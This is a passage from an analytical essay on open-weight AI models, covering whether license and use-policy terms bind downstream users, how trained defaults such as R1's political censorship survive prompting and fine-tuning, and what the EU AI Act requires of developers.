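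Some gaps in the law will remain, because the US Constitution limits what lawmakers can do about hate speech and some disinformation. Henderson and Lemley concede that enforceable terms could let developers police harms that public institutions can't. Whether this counts for or against private rules depends on why the gap exists. If Congress hasn't yet addressed a subject, a license can usefully fill the gap in the meantime. If the Constitution deliberately keeps the government from regulating it, the license gives a company a power that voters decided their representatives shouldn't have. A company can still argue that it has a right to refuse to help with hateful speech, as a bookshop does. That argument supports a developer's choices about what to train its model to do better than it supports rules about what strangers may do with their copies.

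Chae and colleagues don't rely on courts to fill the gaps. They propose several kinds of pressure:

- Downloaders would have to acknowledge the safety information before getting the weights.
- Users of repositories such as Hugging Face would report misuse.
- Well-run models would gain visibility.
- Hosts would delist models that people repeatedly misuse.

They add that weak voluntary rules may invite heavier regulation, which suggests they see licenses partly as a way to avoid legislation. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislation, at least for serious misuse.

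Even so, Henderson and Lemley accept that terms can influence people without court enforcement. A company may comply to avoid an expensive dispute it would probably win, and they cite research that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. If a license works mainly by persuasion, its reasons matter more than a statute's do, because a judge can apply a statute even to people who think it is silly. A fine-tuner who thinks a license clause is silly and doesn't expect a lawsuit will probably ignore it, and calling the clause "industry standard" gives her little reason to comply.

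California's AI Transparency Act uses licenses to enforce a rule written by the legislature. It requires AI providers to build hidden markers into generated content so that people can trace it. Providers must also require their licensees to keep that capability, and must revoke a license within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much with open weights, because it relies on the same licenses whose force they question. The Act does solve one problem that Meta's list leaves open, because a startup can read the legislative record to learn why it has to keep the markers, and can lobby the legislature to change the rule.

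## How much behavior deployers set, and whether they explain it

A developer that leaves decisions to deployers has a good defense if deployers make them. If most deployers use the model as it came, the developer's choices reach the public unchanged, and it becomes harder to argue that someone else should explain them. Researchers have measured parts of this question by looking at which behavior survives prompting or retraining and at what people do with the models they download.

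### What a prompt leaves in place

A deployer can use a system prompt to settle a specific point, such as whether to state doses. General tendencies are harder to change. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested this at Apple on Llama, Mistral and Falcon models. Their main test used 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which person the pronoun meant. For each occupation they calculated

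$$b = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

If a model chose the engineer 70% of the time when the sentence said "he" and 30% of the time when it said "she", b would be 40 percentage points. The researchers measured b from the model's raw next-word predictions, and again after prompting the model to do the task, sometimes with a few worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 for every model, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

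A simple prompt did reduce the larger Llama 3 model's average bias, from about 22% to 10%, but the model still leaned toward men for much the same jobs. The correlations were weaker for some other characteristics, with a low of 0.42 for nationality. The team also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people. The team claims only a correlation. Most earlier studies found that bias carries over poorly when someone fine-tunes a model instead of prompting it, but those studies mainly tested an older type of language model.

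Some defaults also remain when another company hosts the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates the causes of DeepSeek-R1's silence on politically sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's own app uses server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. A company that runs the weights on its own machines avoids those filters but keeps whatever DeepSeek trained into the model.

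Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 still censors many topics that are sensitive in China. They had another model write 30 questions on each of 96 such topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. They also collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that other companies' models treated as harmful. R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of these prompts and gave a stock answer favorable to China on the rest. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Someone using a product built on R1 might not notice that the model had avoided the question. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that these "invisible guardrails" can pass into other companies' products.

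The defaults also vary by language. When Naseh and colleagues translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them in English, so some drop was likely. Still, a deployer that tested only in English could misjudge what its Korean customers would see.

### Which stage of training a default comes from

The kind of reason a developer can give for a behavior depends on the stage of training that produced it. Some habits seem to come mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt made a model change its answer to a question it could answer. (Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear.) Models with only pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, almost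 never followed the cues. In one comparison, the rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers.

Other preferences form earlier. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) examines questions on which a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, strongly favored one answer. The better a preference held up when the question was reworded, the more likely it was to match the model's preference before post-training. Preferences that disappeared with rewording were more often products of post-training.

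*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared Llama 3.1's political leanings before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven political questions. But on a question about stay-at-home parenting, it turned a lean toward "yes" into a lean toward "no" in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

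It's reasonable to ask Meta why its training reversed that answer, though Meta may not have known that it did. But probably nobody chose a leaning that the model absorbed from a vast amount of text. The developer can say where the leaning likely came from and why the company left it alone. That explanation is useful, but it is less of a reason than a housing office gives for a deadline. A deployer that inherits the leaning and only writes a prompt can explain even less.

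### What fine-tuners change by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals. It can also change behavior unrelated to the fine-tuner's purpose, which makes it harder to treat the fine-tuner as the author of every new behavior.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tested several models, and eight fine-tuned versions of each, on a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. Across 2,693 results, both prompting and fine-tuning had significant effects. The social score of one model, Google's Gemma, shifted clearly after fine-tuning on data the researchers thought might matter, but its shift after fine-tuning on a control dataset was too small to be statistically significant. Statistical significance indicates how confident one can be that a score moved, not how far it moved.

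In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually ended up close to each other, with no clear lean to either side. When he asked the models to elaborate on the answers that had changed most, they varied in how readily they justified those answers.

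A fine-tuner in Terry's position could honestly tell a user which data it had used and still have no reason to give for the new political answers. The developer couldn't give one either, because its own model hadn't answered that way.

### How many people keep the defaults

Hugging Face records which model many of its hosted models came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Of the 18 that descend directly from IBM's release, five are fine-tuned versions and the rest are quantized, meaning their weights are stored less precisely so that they can run on smaller machines. People who quantize a model generally want it to behave as it did before.

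Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models in more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, quantized ones made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2022. Models adapted with a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the weights rose from 0.7% to 8.8%. So both leaving behavior alone and changing it have become more common. Much of the adaptation concerns artistic styles for image generators, which has little to do with what a chat assistant refuses.

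Neither team measured behavior. A family tree shows that one model came from another but not how much their answers differ, and a single download may sit unused on a laptop or run a product with a million customers. Laufer and colleagues could also trace only the relationships that uploaders had recorded.

Evidence about products is thinner. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and a survey of people working on other agents. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Two said that the models already did what they needed, and others said that fine-tuning took too much work and had to be redone whenever a new version came out. This is weaker evidence about deployers of open-weight models, because 17 of the 20 teams used closed models. A company that has downloaded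 weights can keep its old version for as long as it likes, so the need to redo fine-tuning should deter it less. One of the three teams using open models had fine-tuned its own.

In the survey, 79% of the systems had prompts that people wrote by hand, either alone or with a model's help. Slightly over half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens, or word fragments, which is less than a page of text. According to the interviews, the very long prompts tended to be for products used by outside customers, where companies wanted many safeguards. A pharmacy's assistant is that kind of product, so its owner may have made more decisions than the average deployer.

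Even so, a page or two of instructions can't cover everything customers ask about, and deployers don't always look for what the instructions miss. Three quarters of the interviewed teams tested their systems without a prepared set of questions and expected answers, relying instead on trial runs with different versions, user feedback and monitoring. These methods catch behavior that customers complain about, but they would probably miss an odd tone on vaccines or a stock answer about Taiwan.

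### Hidden heritage

Chae and colleagues describe the problem of hidden heritage, in which even the developer can be unable to explain a default because the behavior began in another company's model. A developer can inherit behavior by training on another model's text or feedback, copying its preferences, or distilling it.

Knowing which model another was derived from isn't always enough to predict its behavior. R1 censors many political questions, but the six smaller R1 models, which DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, rarely do. When Naseh and colleagues gave the smaller models the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, they censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them.

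The researchers then did the reverse, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also became more likely to censor its answers on other sensitive Chinese topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests were largely unaffected.

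The examples in the training data mattered, not whether the model descended from R1. A fine-tuner who collects a thousand ready-made examples from the internet could pick up a few dozen like these by accident, and the usual tests of ability wouldn't reveal them. A deployer would learn more from a list of the datasets than from the phrase "distilled from R1", and more still from the data itself. Longpre and colleagues report that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025.

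Besides their safety card, Chae and colleagues propose that researchers develop machine-readable records of a model's heritage that would stay attached when others modify the model. Such a record would have helped a fine-tuner find the Taiwan answers, but it wouldn't have included DeepSeek's reason for them.

### What model cards and system prompts explain

The model card is the obvious place for a fine-tuner to give reasons for a change. Laufer and colleagues found that cards get shorter as models move further from the original, with a parent model's card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". Software that writes a card can record the training settings, but not why someone wanted the change.

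The length of a model card is a crude measure of how well it explains a model's behavior. Someone who only quantized a model has little to explain, and a short card with the line "we removed the refusals about medication because our users are nurses" would be better than ten pages of test scores. But many fine-tuners apparently put no special effort into the card, so users who want to know why the behavior changed will often have to ask.

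Checking the original card may not help. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer tested or how the model failed. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, which suggests that demand from deployers hasn't pushed developers to write more. This casts some doubt on Mensch's theory that pressure from application makers will reach model developers, at least for explanations.

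If deployers write down the reasons for their instructions, they do so outside the system prompt. Since people write most system prompts by hand, somebody at the company usually knows why each instruction is there. Publishing the prompt would show customers which behavior the deployer asked for and help them trace a refusal, but it wouldn't by itself explain the deployer's reasons. A customer who read "Do not discuss doses" would know who made the rule but would have to guess its purpose.

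It isn't clear that many deployers consider it their job to explain their rules to users. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance as their top priority, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Explaining rules might come under compliance, governance or neither.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

One fine-tuner that did explain its changes was the AI search company Perplexity. In 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer the political questions the original avoided. DeepSeek's MIT license allowed this, and Perplexity published the new weights.

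Perplexity says in its model card, *R1 1776*, that it made the change to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. In a blog post that eWeek quoted, the company said it couldn't use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". According to eWeek, the name R1 1776 stands for freedom of information. Perplexity also described its method, which Naseh and colleagues summarize. The company identified about 300 censored topics, built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages, and tested the result on more than 1,000 examples. People and language models judged whether the answers were evasive, and the company checked that the model could still do mathematics.

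Someone who thinks Perplexity replaced one political slant with another knows what the company set out to change and can download both models to compare them. Naseh and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that R1 1776 didn't censor any of their 10,030 prompts, which supports Perplexity's main claim.

Perplexity's claim that the model is accurate was less well supported. Naseh and colleagues found a way to make the original R1 answer the same prompts, then asked two OpenAI models which answers were more factual. They chose R1 1776's answers only 42% and 37.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Language models are imperfect judges, and a preference between two answers doesn't show how often either is wrong. But Perplexity can be held to a standard of factual accuracy only because it stated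 that aim.

Perplexity had unusual incentives to be open. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* calls the handling of censored topics the original model's main limitation, so fixing it was good publicity for a company that sells answers to questions. A fine-tuner that makes a model slightly more cautious about medicine has no similar publicity to gain. R1 1776 shows that a fine-tuner can give reasons with modest effort, but not how many do. Perplexity's reasons also cover only what it changed. A company that builds on R1 1776 can point to them if a customer asks about Taiwan, but it still depends on DeepSeek to explain the rest of the model's behavior, and DeepSeek published very little.

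### A hypothetical health app

Suppose a start-up offers an app for people with long-term pain. The example is invented, and it has a longer chain behind it than the pharmacy's assistant. The app runs on a model that a fine-tuner adapted from a developer's open weights, using notes from clinics. A user asks how much ibuprofen she can take in a day. The app replies that it can't advise on doses and suggests she ask a health professional. She complains, and the start-up wants to tell her why it happened. Since it has the weights, it can work backward:

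1. It looks at the log of its output filter. If the filter blocked an answer, the start-up chose that rule and can explain it, unless it adopted a ready-made policy without much thought.
2. It asks the question again without the system prompt. If the model now states a dose, one of the start-up's own instructions caused the refusal.
3. It puts the question to the developer's original model. If that model answers, the fine-tuning is responsible. The fine-tuner may have wanted more caution, or the clinics' notes may have happened to contain many replies telling patients to call the doctor. In the second case it can describe the data but has no reason to give.
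4. It tries the developer's pretrained model, if the developer released one. If that model readily completes a sentence about the maximum dose, post-training probably added the refusal, and only the developer can say whether it meant to.
5. It checks whether the developer trained on another company's model. If so, the refusal may have started there, with people who don't know that the start-up exists.

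The test can mislead the start-up if the system prompt and the developer's training would each have caused the refusal alone. Removing the prompt would then change nothing, and the start-up might conclude that its instruction played no part. To check whether the prompt alone can cause the refusal, it would have to try the same prompt on a model that otherwise answers freely. The studies of persistence also mostly concern political and social answers, and refusals about medicine may follow a different pattern.

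The user can't run any of these checks because she sees only the app, and the developer can't run them all because it has neither the filter nor the prompt. Only the start-up can run them all, which is a good argument for expecting it to find out where a refusal came from, even when it didn't cause the refusal. It can also explain why it kept the refusal, perhaps because many people with long-term pain already take something that doesn't mix well with ibuprofen.

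But at the fourth step the start-up can only infer what the developer intended. If the developer had explained at release that it trained the model to be careful about doses, and why it did so, the start-up could pass that on to the user.

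## Whether the terms bind anyone downstream

A developer's terms have to pass from whoever first downloads the model to a fine-tuner, a host and a deployer, and they can lose their legal force at any of those steps. Meta's Llama license gives a developer about the best chance of binding these later users, because it makes its list of banned uses part of the contract.

### Copyright in a file of numbers

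License conditions get their force from copyright. A programmer can say "you may copy my program if you keep my name on it" because copying it without her permission would infringe her copyright.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights carry any copyright, for two reasons. First, US copyright protects only works by human authors. The Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the person giving instructions the author. Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way, because the developer's staff pick the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual values. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

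Henderson and Lemley reject the comparison a developer could draw between weights and object code, the ones and zeros in which a program runs. Courts protect object code even though people can't read it, but a compiler produces it from a program somebody wrote by hand, and weights have no such human text behind them. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that copyright in the material around the weights would help developers much. Taking whatever the internet offers isn't creative enough for copyright in the selection of training data. The software that runs the model may well qualify, but users can load the same weights with other software.

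The remaining argument is that copying the weights might copy text the developer wrote and owns, if the model has memorized it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers would say this in court, because authors suing AI companies say the same about their own books. European courts have since split on whether a model's weights contain copyrighted works. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, since prompts could reproduce them. As The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports, London's High Court had just rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image model was an infringing copy, finding that its weights didn't contain copyrighted works. Getty's case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). Neither court decided who owns the weights. A developer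 in Germany could try to build on the Munich ruling, but it would be conceding the lyricists' point that a model can contain the works it memorized.

A Chinese court has ruled on ownership more directly. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model on artists' drawings to turn users' selfies into cartoon characters. A company called Yiruike then launched a similar effect in its B612 app, using a model with nearly identical architecture and layer data. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin under China's law against unfair competition, but not under copyright law, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a market advantage from it, and that taking it violated business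 ethics. In September, China's Supreme People's Court added the case to its list of typical cases, which it publishes so that courts apply the law consistently, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*.

This gives Chinese developers a right that American ones may lack, but only against competitors who take a model without permission. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave permission when they chose MIT and Apache licenses. A rule about lost competitive advantage would also be poorly suited to a case in which someone used a model to harass a neighbor.

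Whether license terms on model weights bind downstream users is still an open question in the United States. Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent, though some practitioners have taken a position. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan, a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, says a weights file is "basically data at that point". If he is right, permissive licenses such as Apache lose very little, because users who don't need permission can still do everything those licenses permit. The main effect would be on licenses that contain bans, because those bans might not bind users.

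### Whether anyone agreed

A developer without copyright can still rely on a contract, but it has to show that the user agreed to the terms. A copyright claim would instead depend on her having needed permission.

American courts set a low bar for binding people to terms online. Henderson and Lemley describe three arrangements that the federal appeals court for the western states distinguished in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Terms bind people who have to click to accept them, but not people who merely use a site where the terms are posted. When a notice near a button says that continuing means accepting the terms, the result depends on the details. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier ruling by the same court, *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which held that a link at the bottom of the bookseller's web pages wasn't enough to bind a customer.

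The terms can bind people who download Llama from Meta or Stable Diffusion from Stability AI through the official channels, because they have to click to accept them. But people regularly upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or left out, and anyone can download many of those copies without agreeing to anything. Henderson and Lemley also found a web page, run by Stability AI on another company's platform, where anyone could use Stable Diffusion without seeing a link to any terms. Two people may therefore run identical files when only one of them has promised Meta or Stability AI anything.

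Even a genuine promise may be unenforceable. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that amount to copyright under another name. The federal appeals courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 1996 the appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, so a court can enforce it. The appeals court in New York has been more willing to dismiss such claims. It rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court found its claim too close to a copyright claim.

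Henderson and Lemley think a use policy's clause against training a rival model on the outputs is the least likely to survive, because it is mostly about copying. They think narrow, specific clauses about what the pharmacy does with its assistant, such as one against practicing medicine without a license, might hold.

Other laws offer little support for Meta's ban on removing safety measures, the one clause that protects the model's own behavior. Some lawyers have suggested that stripping out a model's refusals could count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Henderson and Lemley call that a stretch. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people break this law by entering parts of a computer they have no right to enter, not by misusing what they may enter, and a fine-tuner who has downloaded the weights already has all of them. The Copyright Office similarly concluded that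 getting around a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning in ways that avoid them, isn't the kind of circumvention covered by the law against breaking digital locks.

### A use policy next to an Apache license

Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache license, but each company also has a separate usage policy. A deployer could reasonably wonder which document applies.

Chae and colleagues think the license often prevails over the use policy. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work, and obeying a use policy isn't among the conditions for redistribution in Section 4. They also cite Section 9 for the point that nobody has to accept the license. This looks like a slip, because Section 9 deals with warranties that a redistributor chooses to offer, but their argument doesn't depend on that citation.

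Section 4 is also more flexible than they suggest, because it lets people who modify a work add terms to their own version. A start-up that fine-tunes Qwen3 on clinic notes could therefore ban unsupervised medical use of its version, even though Alibaba's own policy does not bind the start-up.

A separate policy could be a contract of its own. If Meta made people click to accept both the license and the policy before downloading Muse Glimmer, the pharmacy in Lyon would have received broad rights and promised not to use some of them. A court would then have to decide how the two documents fit together. Without the click, the policy is a linked page, and the pharmacy could argue that it never agreed to it. A company that downloads Qwen could argue this more easily, since it may never have seen Alibaba's policy.

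### Two steps down

The university lab that released its model under a RAIL license dealt with the start-up, not the pharmacy chain. The start-up promised to put the lab's list of bans into its own contracts. If it did, the pharmacy has promised the start-up to follow the list, and the start-up can enforce that promise. If it left the list out, the pharmacy has made no such promise to anyone, and the lab can complain only to the start-up.

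Henderson and Lemley attribute this to a basic difference between copyright, which holds against everyone, and contract, which binds only the people who made it. Open-source software licenses can be enforced against strangers because they rest on copyright. Someone who gets a GPL program from a friend of a friend and redistributes it without following the terms infringes the author's copyright, even though the two have never been in contact. RAIL licenses pass their terms along in the same way, but if weights carry no copyright, the licensor has no copyright claim against a stranger who breaks those terms.

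Courts have occasionally let terms attached to a particular object or piece of software bind its next owner. They generally dislike doing so when the person imposing the terms doesn't own the thing, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that weights include any property a term could attach to.

The indemnity in the Llama license also binds only those who accept the license. If the pharmacy had bought a finished assistant from a supplier and never accepted the license, the supplier would have to cover Meta's losses. The pharmacy would have to do so only if its contract with the supplier required it.

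The lab may also gain little by suing the start-up that did agree to its terms. The lab gave its model away, so it would struggle to show what it lost when the start-up left out the use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley say it isn't obvious what remedies a developer could get.

### License drift from Hugging Face to GitHub

All this assumes that someone tries to pass the terms along. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked whether people do. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python code that named them. A name can appear in a comment or in unused code, so they analyzed the structure of each file and looked for any of about 11,000 patterns that show a program running a model. This left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models. They then compared the licenses in each project's files with the licenses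 of the models it used.

Of the 362,424 classifiable links between a model and a project's license, 128,568, or 35.5%, were in conflict. In 84.9% of the conflicts, or about 30% of all the links, the model had a license written for AI, a type that often restricts use, and the project had a permissive one. Projects kept a license of the AI type in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licenses, perhaps because programmers have had decades to get used to copyleft.

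A conflict in this study may not be a breach. The MIT license on a project covers the project's own code. If that code only downloads Llama from Hugging Face when it runs, the project hasn't distributed any weights, and its programmers might reasonably think they had no license terms to attach. Jewitt and colleagues still count it as a conflict because they read AI licenses as commonly requiring an application to include the original terms, whatever license its own code has. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which weren't designed for AI licenses, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on what one thinks the licenses require.

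The study is stronger evidence of what people see when they open one of these projects, which is usually a permissive license and no sign that the model inside came with a list of banned uses. For 86.4% of the conflicts, the researchers' software could suggest a compatible license for the project, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than defiance.

Something similar happens earlier in the chain, when people derive one model from another. Laufer and colleagues looked at cases on Hugging Face in which a derived model had a different license from its parent. They found an ordering of the licenses in which 84% of these changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Restrictive licenses mostly came first, with permissive and copyleft ones later, and seven of the first eight were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licenses. A fine-tuner has no authority to replace Meta's terms with Apache's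 by changing a label, but the next person to download the model sees that label and, if she agrees to any terms, agrees to Apache's.

### The enforcement record

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no developer had sued for money or an injunction to enforce its model terms. The only enforcement they knew of was suspending accounts, which doesn't stop people from running a model they have already downloaded. No later suit of this kind seems to have drawn wide attention, though a small filing or a quiet settlement would be easy to miss.

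Developers have had opportunities to enforce their terms in court. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI and others accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid. A member of the US Federal Trade Commission called this unfair competition. Henderson and Lemley still count the dispute among those that no developer had taken to court.

They suggest that the companies have their own reasons not to sue. AI developers train on material collected from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms of service. A developer that persuaded a judge to enforce such terms strictly would help those websites sue it, and one that lost might set a precedent that made everyone's terms unenforceable. They know of companies that have threatened to enforce their terms, including against researchers who published results the companies disliked. A threat costs much less than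 a lawsuit and avoids the risk of losing in court.

Hosting services can remove a model without going to court. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed two models connected with China's leader, Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face's staff, in their published decisions, cited a section of the license on the underlying project. The paper also describes the company's public list of takedown requests from governments and industry, which had ten entries by November 2023. The license may not have prompted the removals, but it gave Hugging Face a rule to cite in public, and someone who disagreed could read the rule and argue that it didn't apply.

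### Llama and the Chinese military

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported the best-known breach of an open-weight use policy, citing papers by Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military material to build ChatBIT, a tool meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions, although Meta's policy banned military use.

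Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and contrary to its policy. It also played down the importance of one outdated model, given how heavily China was investing in its own AI. Meta could do little else, because the researchers had the weights, there was no account to close, and a lawsuit in China over a breach of an American company's use policy was unlikely to succeed.

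Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US government agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models succeeded over Chinese ones. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the announcement, since arrangements with a dozen or so large companies take more than three days to make.

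The ban didn't stop the Chinese researchers. Yet Meta and its American partners thought a public exception was worth having, which makes little sense if everybody believed the ban had no effect. A defense contractor has lawyers who read licenses, and customers who would ask awkward questions about a breach. Klyman expects such companies to comply without a lawsuit, and this is a fairly clear example. But relying on such compliance has a drawback, because the ban had been holding back the users who were easiest to supervise.

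### Terms that work without a court

Companies that obey doubtful terms to stay out of court may also avoid the model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the open-source company Red Hat, told TechTarget that unfamiliar and badly drafted model licenses create legal risk that a real open-source license doesn't. Red Hat has an interest in this view because it sells open-source software, but companies could plausibly react this way. A careful pharmacy chain might choose Muse Glimmer over Llama 4 because its lawyers already know Apache 2.0, even if its assistant would never have broken Meta's rules. Its customers would then get Muse Glimmer's default behavior instead of Llama 4's because of terms that were never enforced.

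Terms also affect people who are in no danger of being sued. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained a model on ChatGPT's output. Google denied the claim, and he returned soon afterward. Henderson and Lemley think researchers take these terms too seriously, given their doubtful legal force. But if the terms are read as a statement of norms, being taken seriously is a kind of success, since people inside a company had a written rule to raise with their managers.

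A fine-tuner can likewise learn from a clause against harassment what the developer would condemn, and other people can cite the clause when a host decides whether to keep her model online. Chae and colleagues argue that policies can create shared standards of conduct where legal remedies are impractical, but people must first come across the policy and find it sensible. Most GitHub projects in the drift study would not meet the first condition.

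When Meta announced in November 2024 that American agencies could use Llama, it gave a reason that critics could dispute. They could ask, for instance, why a use that is too dangerous for a German hospital's military contractor is acceptable for an American one. Meta's reason concerned who the users were, whereas its policy had been written as a rule about what people did. Meta did not put the explanation in the terms. The Llama 4 policy of April 2025 still lists military uses among its bans, so a fine-tuner in another country who reads it will find the rule but not Meta's explanation.

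## What public law asks of developers, modifiers and deployers

License terms bind at most the people who agreed to them, but a statute applies without anyone's agreement. The European Union's AI Act is unusually detailed about the companies behind a model, and it covers developers anywhere in the world that make a general-purpose model available in the EU. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as making it available, even if the download is free.

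The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is "general-purpose". A model that generates language usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much, so the Act covers most chat models that companies build on.

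Under the Act, the developer is a "provider". A company that builds a product on the model, such as a pharmacy chain that makes its own assistant, is also a provider, but of an "AI system". The term "deployer" applies only to an organization that uses a system.

### What a developer must hand over

Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation, and show it to regulators on request
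- give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what a developer must, at a minimum, tell companies that build its model into their own AI systems. The list includes the tasks the model is intended to perform, its license, "the acceptable use policies applicable" and where the training data came from. A developer would therefore have to point those companies to its use policy even if nobody could find it from the download page. The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to write a use policy, so a developer without one has nothing to report on this point.

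Annex XII doesn't require the developer to explain why its policy bans what it bans, or to disclose which requests it trained the model to refuse. Article 53 also requires information that gives companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the pharmacy could argue that a trained refusal is a "limitation". That seems a fair reading. The developer could answer that the details are a trade secret, which the same article protects. Even if the request succeeded, the pharmacy would get a description of the refusal without the reason for it.

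The duty to regulators comes closer to a duty to give reasons. Annex XI, which sets out the technical documentation, requires the key design choices in training, "including the rationale and assumptions made". If Meta decided to make a model cautious about medicine, that would arguably be a key design choice, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, could ask Meta to explain it. But regulators must keep what they receive confidential, so the pharmacy's customer would never see the explanation.

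Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its Model Documentation Form puts the items from both annexes in one template and marks who may receive each. The use policy and the license go to companies downstream, while the explanation of design choices goes to regulators. According to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter issue from early 2026, Mistral had signed the code and Meta had not. A developer that does not sign has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies, and the Commission expects it to explain why those means are good enough.

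Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into one group about safety, security and monitoring, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content. The Office doesn't seem to have asked in either group why a model answers as it does.

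### The open-source exemption

A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It then doesn't have to tell companies about a use policy or explain design choices to regulators, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary.

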